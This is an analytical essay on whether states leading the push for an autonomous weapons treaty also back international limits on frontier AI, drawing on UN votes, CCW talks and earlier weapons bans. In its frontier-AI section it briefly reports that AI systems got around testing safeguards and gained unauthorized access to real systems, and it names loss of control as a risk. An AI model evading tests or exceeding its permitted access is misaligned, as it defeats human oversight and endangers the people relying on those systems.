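# Whether states championing an autonomous weapons treaty also back limits on frontier AI

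## The two causes and how support for each is judged

An autonomous weapons system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, hold a conversation or work through a long task on a computer. Governments have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and most now support a binding treaty. International rules for frontier AI are newer and much less settled.

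Support for the weapons treaty appears to match support for limits on frontier AI only loosely, though this is still to be tested. Advocates of both causes talk about keeping machines under human control. Some of the states that lead on the treaty have joined calls for control of frontier AI, but many have not, and some governments that oppose the treaty have. Ireland was one of seven states that proposed treaty negotiations in November 2026 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Its prime minister was also among the first to sign the Call for Control, a leaders' statement that Norway and Finland launched in September (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The other six states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) are not on the launch list. Australia and Estonia are, although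 *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) names both among the treaty's 12 opponents.

### Autonomous weapons and the "two-tier" approach

A weapon is autonomous if it picks the target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that this separates autonomous weapons from software that advises a human commander and from weapons that strike a target a human has already chosen. A drone sent over a valley to strike any tank it detects is therefore autonomous, even though a human chose tanks as the type of target, but a missile that a soldier fires at a particular tank is not. Under the UN expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon still qualifies if an operator has set the parameters of the target.

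Most treaty proposals would not outlaw all such weapons. Under the "two-tier" approach, states would prohibit some systems and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and has pressed for new rules, sets out its version in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. The ICRC would prohibit weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and would limit the types of target, area, duration and scale of use for all others. The expert group's draft contains similar restrictions, such as requiring that operators be able to switch a weapon off in good time.

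"Ban" is therefore loose shorthand, and the ICRC states that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". Fleck still writes that 127 countries "support the ban", using data from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. *The Political Landscape* (2025) describes an earlier count from the same project more exactly, as 129 countries in favour of legally binding instruments. Some of those governments do want all autonomous weapons prohibited. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, attributes that position to African, Latin American and Caribbean states and to the Non-Aligned Movement, and lists Austria, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands as leading supporters of two tiers. In her table, the two-tier camp would accept either a treaty or "soft law", meaning commitments without legal force, so a government can favour two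 tiers without favouring a treaty.

Supporters of a two-tier treaty also disagree about where to draw the line between the tiers. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC welcomed the group's draft as a basis for negotiations but objected that it did not prohibit weapons that target people. Two governments can therefore both endorse "a two-tier treaty" while disagreeing on a question as important as whether to ban these weapons.

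Most of the bargaining has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty through which states restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 parties, and one of its protocols prohibited blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread. The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2014 and in 2016 set up the Group of Governmental Experts that wrote the draft. They decide by consensus, so in practice every party has a veto. India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used it to block proposals for negotiations (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In November 2026 the parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Article 8 of the convention offers a way around the veto, because it allows a majority of the parties, 65 or more, to trigger a negotiating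 conference open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

### Frontier AI and the risks governments name

There is no agreed threshold for what counts as frontier AI, and the frontier moves with every new generation of models. The leaders who signed the Call for Control did not define the term. They were more specific about their reasons, citing AI systems that had got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. These reasons cover two different concerns. One is misuse, where a person uses a capable model to attack computer networks. The other is loss of control, where a model acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend and cannot stop.

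Biological attack is the other form of misuse raised in this debate, though the Call's text does not mention it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists engineered pandemics among the dangers that justify binding international limits. The campaign has prominent signatories, but a former president's signature does not commit the country he or she once led.

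"Frontier AI limits" here means rules that restrict developing or releasing frontier models, from mandatory testing to bans. A state can want these limits without a weapons treaty, or the reverse, because the two would mostly apply to different things.

A cheap armed drone might circle a set area and dive at any vehicle whose heat pattern matches one in its memory. It selects and attacks targets without a human, so it meets the draft definition, but it needs no frontier model. It may need nothing most people would call AI, since, as Creutz notes, a weapon can also get its autonomy from a predefined sequence of actions. A government whose towns lie within range of such drones has good reason to want a treaty, but testing rules for frontier models would not protect those towns. A frontier model that finds security flaws in a hospital's network may do great harm in the wrong hands, but a treaty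 on autonomous weapons would not cover it, because it is not a weapon that selects and engages a target in the CCW's sense. A government can fear that model and still want to arm its own drones without restriction.

The two subjects overlap when a frontier model is used inside a weapon, because both sets of rules would apply. Creutz reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon ended its cooperation with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But a government that speaks only about frontier models in weapons has taken a position on weapons, and its views on frontier models in general remain unknown.

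### A scale of support for frontier AI limits

Governments rarely declare themselves simply for or against limits on frontier AI. A six-step scale allows a finer comparison.

| Level | Recorded position | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No recorded position on frontier AI | Silence, or statements about AI in weapons only |
| 1 | General words on safe AI | AI should be safe, trustworthy and of benefit to all |
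| 2 | Acknowledges severe risks from frontier models | A warning about loss of control or catastrophic misuse, with no rule attached |
| 3 | Asks for mandatory testing or incident reporting | Developers must test models before release, or report serious failures |
| 4 | Asks for an international body with thresholds and verification, or for binding red lines | States agree on limits and on a way to check them |
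| 5 | Asks for a prohibition or a halt | Nobody may build models of a certain kind, or development stops for a time |

The Call for Control covers several of these steps. Its signatories acknowledge "serious risks to safety and security" (level 2) and ask for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents (level 3). They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. That last request only just puts a signatory at level 4, because exploring an institution is much weaker than proposing one, and the request for mandatory testing is addressed to companies without mentioning a law to compel them.

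The Paris Declaration, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026, belongs at level 3. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and call for quick results on incident reporting and verification (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) summarizes the pledge as testing the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and sharing warnings about serious incidents. The declaration opens with a wish for AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", which on its own would be rated level 1.

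A state's level is the highest one that its own words or signature support, and it matters which of the two the level rests on. The levels rank positions but don't measure the distance between them, so an average across a group of states would mean little. The scale leaves out capacity-building, which is help for countries to gain the computing power, data, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Asking for such help does not lower a state's level. The leaders behind the Call asked in a single sentence for both stronger oversight and no wider gap in access to AI's benefits.

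### Lead states, supporting states and the overlap ratio

A lead state is one that has tabled a treaty proposal or resolution on autonomous weapons, or hosted a conference in support of a treaty. The seven states that tabled the November 2026 proposal are lead states, as are Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, which hosted conferences. A supporting state has called for or endorsed a binding treaty but has neither tabled a proposal or resolution nor hosted a conference.

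Counting how many of these states signed a text on frontier AI is not enough, because a text that half the world signs will pick up plenty of them by chance. The overlap ratio corrects for this:

overlap ratio = (share of the group that joined the text) ÷ (share of all UN members that joined it)

As an invented example, if the UN had 200 members and 40 of them signed a statement, the general rate would be 20%. If 3 of 10 lead states signed, their rate would be 30% and the ratio would be 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5, meaning that lead states signed at one and a half times the general rate. A ratio of 1 would mean that states leading on weapons signed at the same rate as UN members overall, and a ratio below 1 would mean that they signed at a lower rate.

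The ratio is unstable for small groups. If only 2 of the 10 had signed, it would have dropped from 1.5 to 1. For large groups, the ratio has a low maximum. If about 127 of the UN's 193 members support a weapons treaty, the ratio for that whole camp cannot rise much above 1.5 (193 ÷ 127), even if every signatory comes from it. A high ratio also would not show why the group signed more often. Wealth, region or friendly relations with the government that drafted the text might account for it just as well as a shared concern about machines.

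### What votes, signatures, speeches and negotiating positions can show

UN votes are the easiest evidence to collect but often the weakest, so a yes vote alone does not make a state a supporter. The General Assembly adopted its 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. A few months later Automated Decision Research counted 129 treaty supporters, so at least 37 of the yes votes came from governments outside that count. They could vote yes because the Assembly's resolutions require so little. In its 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Assembly only noted the Secretary-General's calls for treaty negotiations and asked the CCW's parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots complained that this did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiating.

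Agreement by consensus is even harder to interpret. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on the expert group's final text that September. These included governments that had spent the session cutting the text down, so the figure doesn't show near-universal support.

A signature shows that a government endorsed a particular text on a particular date, but not which parts it cared about or whether it would make any sacrifice to see them carried out. The first signatories of statements like the Call for Control are also limited to the leaders whom the organisers approached and persuaded in time. The Call stayed open for endorsement after its launch, so a name missing in September may appear later.

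Speeches are better evidence of priorities because a government chooses its own subject and wording, but a speech commits it to little, and delegates adjust what they say to their audience. Speeches can also leave out much of a government's reasoning. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, interviewed state representatives from every UN regional group and found that governments weigh many considerations they seldom mention in the public debate. As a result, the debate wrongly appears to be a simple choice between a treaty and no treaty.

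Negotiating positions deserve the most weight, because a government that asks for a phrase to be added or removed uses up effort and goodwill, usually against someone else's objection. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to the expert group's report, which lost its references to the design and development of weapons and to ethical considerations. A vote would have revealed less about their positions. But the hardest bargaining often happens in private. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) follows the November talks almost phrase by phrase, but its account of Russia's instructions from Moscow relies on what delegates said quietly in the hallways. Løvold also writes for the publication of an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

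The totals depend on which evidence is counted. In September 2026 Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. By the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number backing a binding instrument at 98. Fleck's figure of 127 includes positions from General Assembly meetings as well as the CCW. These figures could all be correct, because a state can want a treaty without wanting to start negotiating one now, and not every supporter speaks at every meeting.

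Silence is the most common finding and the easiest to misread. A small foreign ministry may have nobody assigned to frontier AI, or its government may be undecided. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns in its summary of the July 2026 talks on cyber security, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, that readers should not take a state's absence from the summary as a lack of support for a position. The same caution applies to frontier AI. Level 0 means that no position is on record. Calling a government an opponent requires further evidence, such as a vote against a text, a stated objection or a request to strike out a clause.

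## Theory and precedent: do weapons-ban coalitions move on to new causes?

Coalitions that form against one weapon tend to move on to the next, but they lose members, mostly governments that see the next ban as a threat to their own defence. The states now leading on autonomous weapons joined the earlier bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons more often than UN members in general. It is harder to say whether this pattern extends to a civilian technology like frontier AI, and four accounts of how governments form their positions lead to different answers.

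### Identity, interest, development and institutions

On the identity account, some governments see themselves as humanitarian leaders and take up new causes because doing so fits that self-image. The idea comes from a theory political scientists developed in the 1990s about norms, or shared standards of how states should behave. "Norm entrepreneurs", usually campaigners or a few committed officials, persuade a critical mass of governments to adopt a new standard. Once about a third of states have adopted it, others start to join because they want legitimacy or want to fit in with their peers, and because their leaders like to think well of themselves. The landmine ban fits this pattern closely. About 60 states backed a ban by May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty in Ottawa that December (Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026)).

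New norms also spread more easily when campaigners can attach them to established ones, as opponents of chemical weapons did with the much older taboo on poison. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) lists this among the standard explanations for why activists pick one cause over another, and credits it to Keck and Sikkink and to Price, who studied the landmine campaign. Advocates of frontier AI limits could readily attach theirs to the demand for human control, which already recurs in the debate on autonomous weapons.

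If identity drives states' positions, the states leading the push for an autonomous weapons treaty should back limits on frontier AI more often than other states of similar wealth and region, and more strongly than states that merely endorse the treaty. They should also justify both positions as a duty to humanity. It would count against this explanation if most of the lead states said nothing about frontier AI, or if the governments pushing hardest for limits had little humanitarian record.

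On the interest account, a state's support for limits depends on what it would lose from them. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so Austria or Costa Rica would lose almost nothing directly from a rule that delays the release of a new model. Much of the support for banning landmines similarly came from countries that neither made nor used them and so gave up nothing by renouncing them. But a country without a frontier developer is also a customer of foreign ones. Its hospitals, banks and ministries may run on foreign models, and its government may be courting a foreign company to build a data centre. Such a country would lose something from limits that anger its supplier or keep the newest model out of the country for a year.

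This makes the account hard to disprove, because any support can be explained by a state having little to lose, and any reluctance by its dependence. The account can be tested only if someone specifies in advance which states are exposed. States with a frontier developer or a large foreign investment pending should then hold back, and states with neither should sign readily, whatever they think about weapons. Evidence against the account would include a government pressing for mandatory testing of its own country's leading developer, or equally exposed states dividing according to their records on weapons, as the identity account predicts.

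Poorer states may worry less about dangerous AI models than about losing access to useful ones. Governments that make this development-first argument cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as the precedent. The treaty recognised five nuclear-armed states and required all other parties to renounce nuclear weapons. In return, all parties undertook to negotiate towards disarmament and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five still have their arsenals, and supplier countries restrict exports of sensitive nuclear equipment. A government that sees the treaty in this light may suspect that limits on the most capable AI models are meant to keep the current leaders ahead.

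If this account is right, support for limits should divide by income within the weapons-treaty camp. Rich lead states would ask for testing and thresholds, while poor ones would ask for computing power and a say in the rules. The poor states would sign texts on limits only if they came with promises of access. It would count against this account if a poor lead state asked for binding limits without such a promise, or gave up language on access to save a testing rule.

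However, nearly every developing country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the grievance, and developing countries make up most of the membership of the 2017 nuclear ban, which applies the same prohibition to every party. Their complaint seems to be about unequal rules more than strict ones. They might therefore accept a flat ban on certain AI models more readily than a licensing system that leaves today's developers in place, even though the ban is more drastic.

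On the institutional account, a state's positions on autonomous weapons and frontier AI have little to do with each other because different people write them. Disarmament diplomats handle autonomous weapons, digital or economy ministries usually handle AI, and the two may never consult each other. Governments created part of this separation. Creutz recounts that after a UN human rights expert called for national moratoriums in 2013, governments moved the subject of autonomous weapons from human rights bodies to arms control bodies. The Geneva expert group then considered only lethal systems. Even military AI in general is discussed separately, with its own General Assembly resolution and a series of summits begun by the Netherlands and South Korea. Blanchard and Goussac think states may be missing an opportunity to bring these discussions together.

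Some of the separation is also tactical. Officials told Blanchard and Goussac that treaty supporters seemed to be deliberately keeping discussions outside Geneva modest to avoid losing a small group of mostly Western states that accept only the CCW as a forum. A lead state might avoid linking autonomous weapons to frontier AI for the same reason, in which case we could not infer its view of frontier models from its silence.

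The institutional account predicts an overlap ratio near 1 and many states with no recorded position. A link should appear only where a head of government takes charge of both subjects, or where a small foreign ministry assigns both to one official. It would be evidence against this account if disarmament ambassadors regularly attended general AI talks and repeated their arguments about weapons there.

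The accounts differ in what they predict for Austria and Sierra Leone, which both lead on the weapons treaty and have no frontier developer. If identity determines a state's position, both should back limits on frontier AI. If development comes first, Austria should back limits and Sierra Leone should ask for access. On the institutional account, each government's position depends on who handles the subject in Vienna or Freetown, and either government may have said nothing at all. The interest account gives no clear prediction until someone works out how far each country relies on foreign models and money. More than one account could be right. For example, identity might shape what a government would say about frontier AI, while institutions determine whether it says anything.

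### Whether visible victims matter to governments

Campaigning is easier against a weapon whose victims the public can see. Keck and Sikkink argued that campaigns spread best across borders when they involve bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people and a short chain of events connects the harm to its cause. Landmines meet both conditions because a soldier lays a mine and a child steps on it. The same argument may explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the temperance movement, which shared many of their organisers, never won over a critical mass of states.

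Frontier AI fits this description badly. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, and a patient dies because the scanners are down. The causal chain from the developer to the death runs through the criminal, the hospital's outdated software and the patient's illness. Loss of control over AI is even harder to campaign on, because it threatens people in general rather than a particular group of victims who could speak about it.

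Yet the campaign against autonomous weapons started with much the same handicap. When activists launched it in London in April 2013, they could point to no identifiable victims and had no state willing to sponsor the cause, and the weapons were too complicated for a catchy message, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen point out. Carpenter's *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011) had cited autonomous weapons as an example of a weapon that campaigners were ignoring. She later asked, in *The Politics of Advocacy* (World Politics Review), why they had chosen a weapon that did not yet exist over depleted uranium, which is used in armour-piercing shells and suspected of harming thousands of people.

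Carpenter argues that a few well-connected organisations, above all the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, strongly influence which causes others take up. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think these gatekeepers have less control, and give more weight to individual professionals who move between organisations and steer them towards causes that suit the professionals' own expertise. Both explanations allow for a campaign without victims, so the bodily-harm argument can at best partly explain which causes campaigners choose.

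The evidence on governments is mixed. Blanchard and Goussac suggest that a lack of public outrage may explain why states responded slowly to the first warnings about autonomous weapons, between 2010 and 2013. The slow pace since then is consistent with that. Governments signed a landmine treaty 14 months after the first Ottawa conference in October 1996, and a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, 22 months after talks opened in Oslo. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than 12 years without starting to negotiate a treaty. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the landmine and cluster munitions talks, unlike those in Geneva, took place outside the CCW and its consensus rule.

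Governments can also ban a weapon before it has claimed victims, as they did with blinding lasers, or leave a ban while the weapon is still harming people. Landmines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020 (Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026)), while five states were leaving the landmine treaty. Some 127 states now support a treaty on autonomous weapons, although according to Creutz it is unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon has ever killed anyone in battle.

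The existence of victims probably has more effect on how quickly governments act, and how much they will risk for a treaty, than on whether they declare support. For frontier AI, that would mean many governments signing statements of support but doing little hard bargaining over a treaty.

### How far earlier coalitions carried over

Later weapons bans built on earlier ones. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, describes the cluster munitions convention as inspired by the landmine treaty. Membership figures show how many governments moved from each ban to the next. The table covers nine lead states: the seven that submitted the November 2026 proposal on autonomous weapons, plus Costa Rica and Sierra Leone.

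| Treaty | Parties | NATO members that belong (of 32) | Lead states that belong (of 9) | Overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | 161 | 26 | 9 | 1.2 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | about 110 | 23 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 74 | 0 | 7 | 2.1 |

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the landmine treaty had 166 parties before the recent withdrawals. That leaves 161, unless others have joined since. The figures for the other two treaties are from the end of 2025 and may have changed slightly. The ratios exclude a few parties, such as the Holy See, that are not UN members.

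The ratio for landmines is low because nearly every state joined that ban, so even full membership among the lead states could not raise it further. The nuclear ban is more informative because only about 36% of UN members belong to it, compared with seven of the nine lead states. If one fewer lead state belonged, the ratio would fall from 2.1 to about 1.8, still well above 1.

Several of these governments also led on the nuclear ban. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico were among those that pushed the General Assembly to open negotiations, and a Costa Rican diplomat, Elayne Whyte, chaired them. This overlap is the best evidence for the identity account, at least for moves from one weapons ban to another.

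Belgium and Brazil are the two lead states missing from the nuclear column. Belgium is a NATO member, while Brazil signed the ban in 2017 but had not ratified it by the end of 2025. Brazil is also the only lead state outside the cluster munitions convention, and its arms industry has produced these weapons.

Membership figures are much less informative about the wider group of 127 treaty supporters. The UN has only 193 members and about 157 of them belong to the landmine treaty, so at least 91 states must be in both groups. If the two positions were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 103. There are also exceptions in both directions. Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013 but belongs to none of the three earlier treaties. Australia belongs to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties but opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons.

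### Who dropped out, and why

No NATO member has joined the nuclear ban. The alliance relies on nuclear weapons, chiefly American ones, to deter attack. The treaty bars its parties from helping or encouraging anyone to possess such weapons, or from letting anyone station them on their territory. Belgium, where analysts believe the United States keeps nuclear bombs, could not comply without having them removed.

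Norway is a difficult case for the identity account. It hosted the conference that adopted the landmine treaty in 1997, started the talks on cluster munitions a decade later, and in 2013 held the first international conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. But it stayed away from the 2017 negotiations on a nuclear ban, as did Canada, which had led the effort against landmines. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the only vote against the final text. Sweden, then outside the alliance, voted in favour but announced two years later that it would not sign. These governments had the humanitarian record the identity account relies on, but their security ties outweighed it.

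Some states reconsidered the landmine treaty after joining it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five are NATO members that border Russia, and they cited a growing Russian military threat (Reuters' *Factbox-Which countries are quitting a key landmine treaty and why?* (2025)). Abramson describes these withdrawals as the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty, and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines. Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention, in March 2025, while the other four had never joined it.

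The Mine Ban Treaty does not let a country at war withdraw, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension either. The United States never joined, but it used to defend its position by pointing to the Korean peninsula, an argument it would hardly have needed if no norm existed. In December 2025 its defence secretary ordered a new policy with no geographic restrictions on mine use.

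The response to the withdrawals shows which governments would make some effort to defend the norm. The parties expressed "regret" in their joint report. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that the wording was too weak. Four of those five states were among those that submitted the proposal on autonomous weapons 11 months later. The European states behind that proposal, Austria, Belgium and Ireland, did not join the objection. They may have been reluctant to rebuke fellow EU members, though they could have protested in other ways.

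Finland and Estonia both left the landmine treaty but still supported parts of the wider agenda. In September 2025, after giving notice that it would leave, Finland was among 42 states, including the other Nordic countries, that called for urgent action on autonomous weapons. A year later it launched the Call for Control with Norway. Estonia signed the Call but opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons. The interest account explains these cases better than a simple story in which humanitarian leaders carry the cause forward, since a small state on Russia's border may want to keep its own weapons options open and still want stricter rules for other countries' AI models.

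### From weapons to a civilian technology

Much of what carries over between weapons campaigns is practical. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that campaigners build working relationships and learn about UN procedure, international law and military data, which makes the next campaign easier. Diplomats presumably benefit in the same way. But negotiating rules on cluster munitions teaches them little about which tests an AI model should pass before release or how to inspect a computing cluster.

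The legal basis for an autonomous weapons treaty also does not extend easily to limits on frontier AI. The CCW's rules against indiscriminate attacks and unnecessary suffering do not apply to a model that writes software for an insurance company.

Joining also has different consequences. A state that joins the landmine treaty binds its own army and clears its own minefields, so its citizens are safer even if the United States never joins. A state without frontier developers that joins a treaty on frontier AI binds almost nobody. Theorists of norms call a state "critical" if the goal cannot be achieved without it. For landmines, Britain and France were critical because both produced them, and their decision to support the ban in mid-1997 may have helped to bring in others. For frontier AI, the critical states are the United States and China. If a hundred other states signed, most frontier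 developers would still be unrestricted, and because signing would require so little of those states, it would be weak evidence of their commitment.

The three treaties are also a biased sample, because a coalition that falls apart before it wins a treaty leaves no membership list to compare. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen list other campaigns, against small arms, depleted uranium and the use of explosive weapons in populated areas, and note that results have varied.

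Landmines also had no civilian use that mattered to health or education ministries. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a closer comparison, because it allows international inspectors into civilian chemical plants, and 193 states have joined it. But it prohibits only weapons, and factories may still make many of the same chemicals for peaceful purposes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went further by phasing out chemicals used in civilian products such as refrigerators and spray cans, because they were destroying the ozone layer. It gave developing countries extra time to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for substitutes. These terms are closer than anything in the landmine treaty to what developing countries would seek on AI if the development-first account is right.

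## Votes and proposals: which states lead on the weapons treaty

Ten states can reasonably count as leaders on an autonomous weapons treaty. More than 160 vote for the UN's resolutions on these weapons, 130 have endorsed a binding treaty at some point, and 76 have said they are ready to negotiate, but only about a dozen backed the fastest plan for a treaty in November 2026.

### The General Assembly votes

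Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023, building on a 2022 joint statement by 70 states. UN members vote on each resolution twice, first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member, and some weeks later in the full General Assembly.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
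| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | – |

In each year from 2023 to 2025, the number of yes votes changed between the committee vote and the Assembly vote weeks later, more likely because small delegations missed one of the votes than because governments changed their minds. In 2023 it fell by 12 between the committee vote reported by Stop Killer Robots and the Assembly vote reported by Human Rights Watch (2024). In 2025 it rose by eight, to the 164 in the UN General Assembly record. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the smaller rise in 2024 to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, which recorded a yes only at the second vote.

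In 2023 the Assembly asked only for a report on governments' views, a request described in CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The Secretary-General received 58 submissions from more than 73 countries. The next year's resolution, described in Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, set up talks in New York open to every member, and 96 states attended them in May 2025. The 2025 text, which Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* calls "a modest approach", did not provide for a second round of talks.

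On 29 October 2026, the committee went further and called on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese report on the autumn's diplomacy. A yes vote on this is better evidence that a government wants a treaty than a yes in 2023, but it is still weak. "Instrument" can mean a document without legal force, and the request went to a forum where any one opponent could block it, so a government could vote yes without expecting a treaty to follow.

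The votes against are also a poor guide to who opposes a treaty. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no in October 2026, and China abstained. Campaigners list 12 states as opponents, seven of which did not vote no. India is one of the seven, although it voted no in 2023.

Explanations of votes are more informative than the votes themselves. According to the United Nations record of the 2023 committee meeting, Russia announced that it would vote against four particular paragraphs as well as the whole draft, which shows more precisely what it objected to. The United States was not among the three states that voted no in 2024. It also voted that year for a separate resolution on military AI, then voted against a similar one in 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation warned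 of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That objection would apply just as well to international limits on frontier models, so the delegation's reasons give some indication of the American position on those limits, which its vote alone would not.

Co-sponsoring a resolution takes slightly more commitment than voting for it. Austria had 30 co-sponsors for its 2025 resolution, including Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela also co-sponsored it, so the group was much more varied than the states usually associated with humanitarian disarmament. Panama did not co-sponsor it but joined the push for negotiations a year later.

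### Supporters, opponents and the undecided

Automated Decision Research keeps the best-known count of states' positions. In January 2026 it counted 127 states in favour of a treaty, 12 against and 53 undecided. By September the number in favour had reached 130, according to its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). If none of the 12 opponents has changed position, about 50 states remain undecided.

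Each of the 130 states has expressed general support at some point since the project began monitoring them. A government may have made its statement years ago, under different leaders, and never returned to the subject. The figure is a reasonable measure of how widely the idea is accepted, but not of how many foreign ministries are working on it.

The 12 opponents Fleck names are Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have little else in common. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement, and that nobody can transfer responsibility for an attack to a machine. It objected to the legal form of a treaty. It wanted "effective rules" instead of binding provisions, and it wanted the states with the most advanced technology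 to take part. A government that reasons this way could easily accept voluntary testing of frontier models, or even press for it. Australia and Estonia oppose a treaty but have already signed the Call for Control.

Opponents of a treaty take up a disproportionate share of the discussion. Automated Decision Research counted 26 countries that made at least five statements at the expert group's March 2026 session. Of these, eight oppose a treaty, 13 support one and five have not declared a position. That means two-thirds of all opponents spoke this often, compared with a tenth of supporters. By the last morning of the September session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea, all opponents, had spoken ten times or more.

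Some of this imbalance comes from how supporters organise. Many African governments speak through the African Group, and states that agree with Austria need not repeat what it has just said. Some supporters are also not parties to the CCW. Still, most of the 130 have little on record in the negotiations beyond the endorsement itself. Five of the lead states (Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama) were among the 26, and Austria spoke more often than any country except Russia.

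### From 42 states to a majority of the parties

A smaller group of states has said it is ready to start negotiating. In September 2025 Brazil read a statement on behalf of 42 countries, calling the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. By the end of that year, 46 countries had taken this position. Another 26 joined them at the March 2026 session, partly through a statement by the African Group. Four more joined in September 2026, when Brazil delivered an updated statement for 47 countries. This brought the total to 76, including 70 parties to the CCW.

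The 70 states behind Brazil's statement are a majority of the convention's 128 parties, and more than the 65 needed to call a negotiating conference under Article 8. They promised to work with all delegations towards a consensus outcome, which meant they were ready to negotiate as long as Russia and the United States agreed. They did not threaten to use Article 8.

The 76 include states that have never explicitly endorsed a binding treaty and may have been willing to negotiate towards something weaker, so they are not simply the keenest of the 130. The 76 had also endorsed versions of the draft stronger than the one the expert group adopted on 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch, the group's cuts in the last days included references to predictability, reliability, explainability (whether people can work out why a system did what it did) and traceability. Regulators of civilian AI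 often ask for the same qualities, so the cuts removed some of the wording closest to a general standard for AI systems.

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a negotiating mandate, a step beyond declaring themselves ready to negotiate. Under the plan, an expert group open to all would negotiate for 25 days in 2027, over three sessions in Geneva, and submit a draft of the convention's sixth protocol to the parties' annual meeting later that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The seven resubmitted the plan as a conference paper dated 13 November, arguing that negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements during the talks, without another round of discussion first.

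The proposal contained no prohibitions or restrictions of its own and relied on the expert group's September text for substance. It therefore shows how quickly the seven wanted a treaty, but not how strict they wanted it to be. That makes it hard to compare with their views on frontier AI, where the main question is usually how strict the rules should be.

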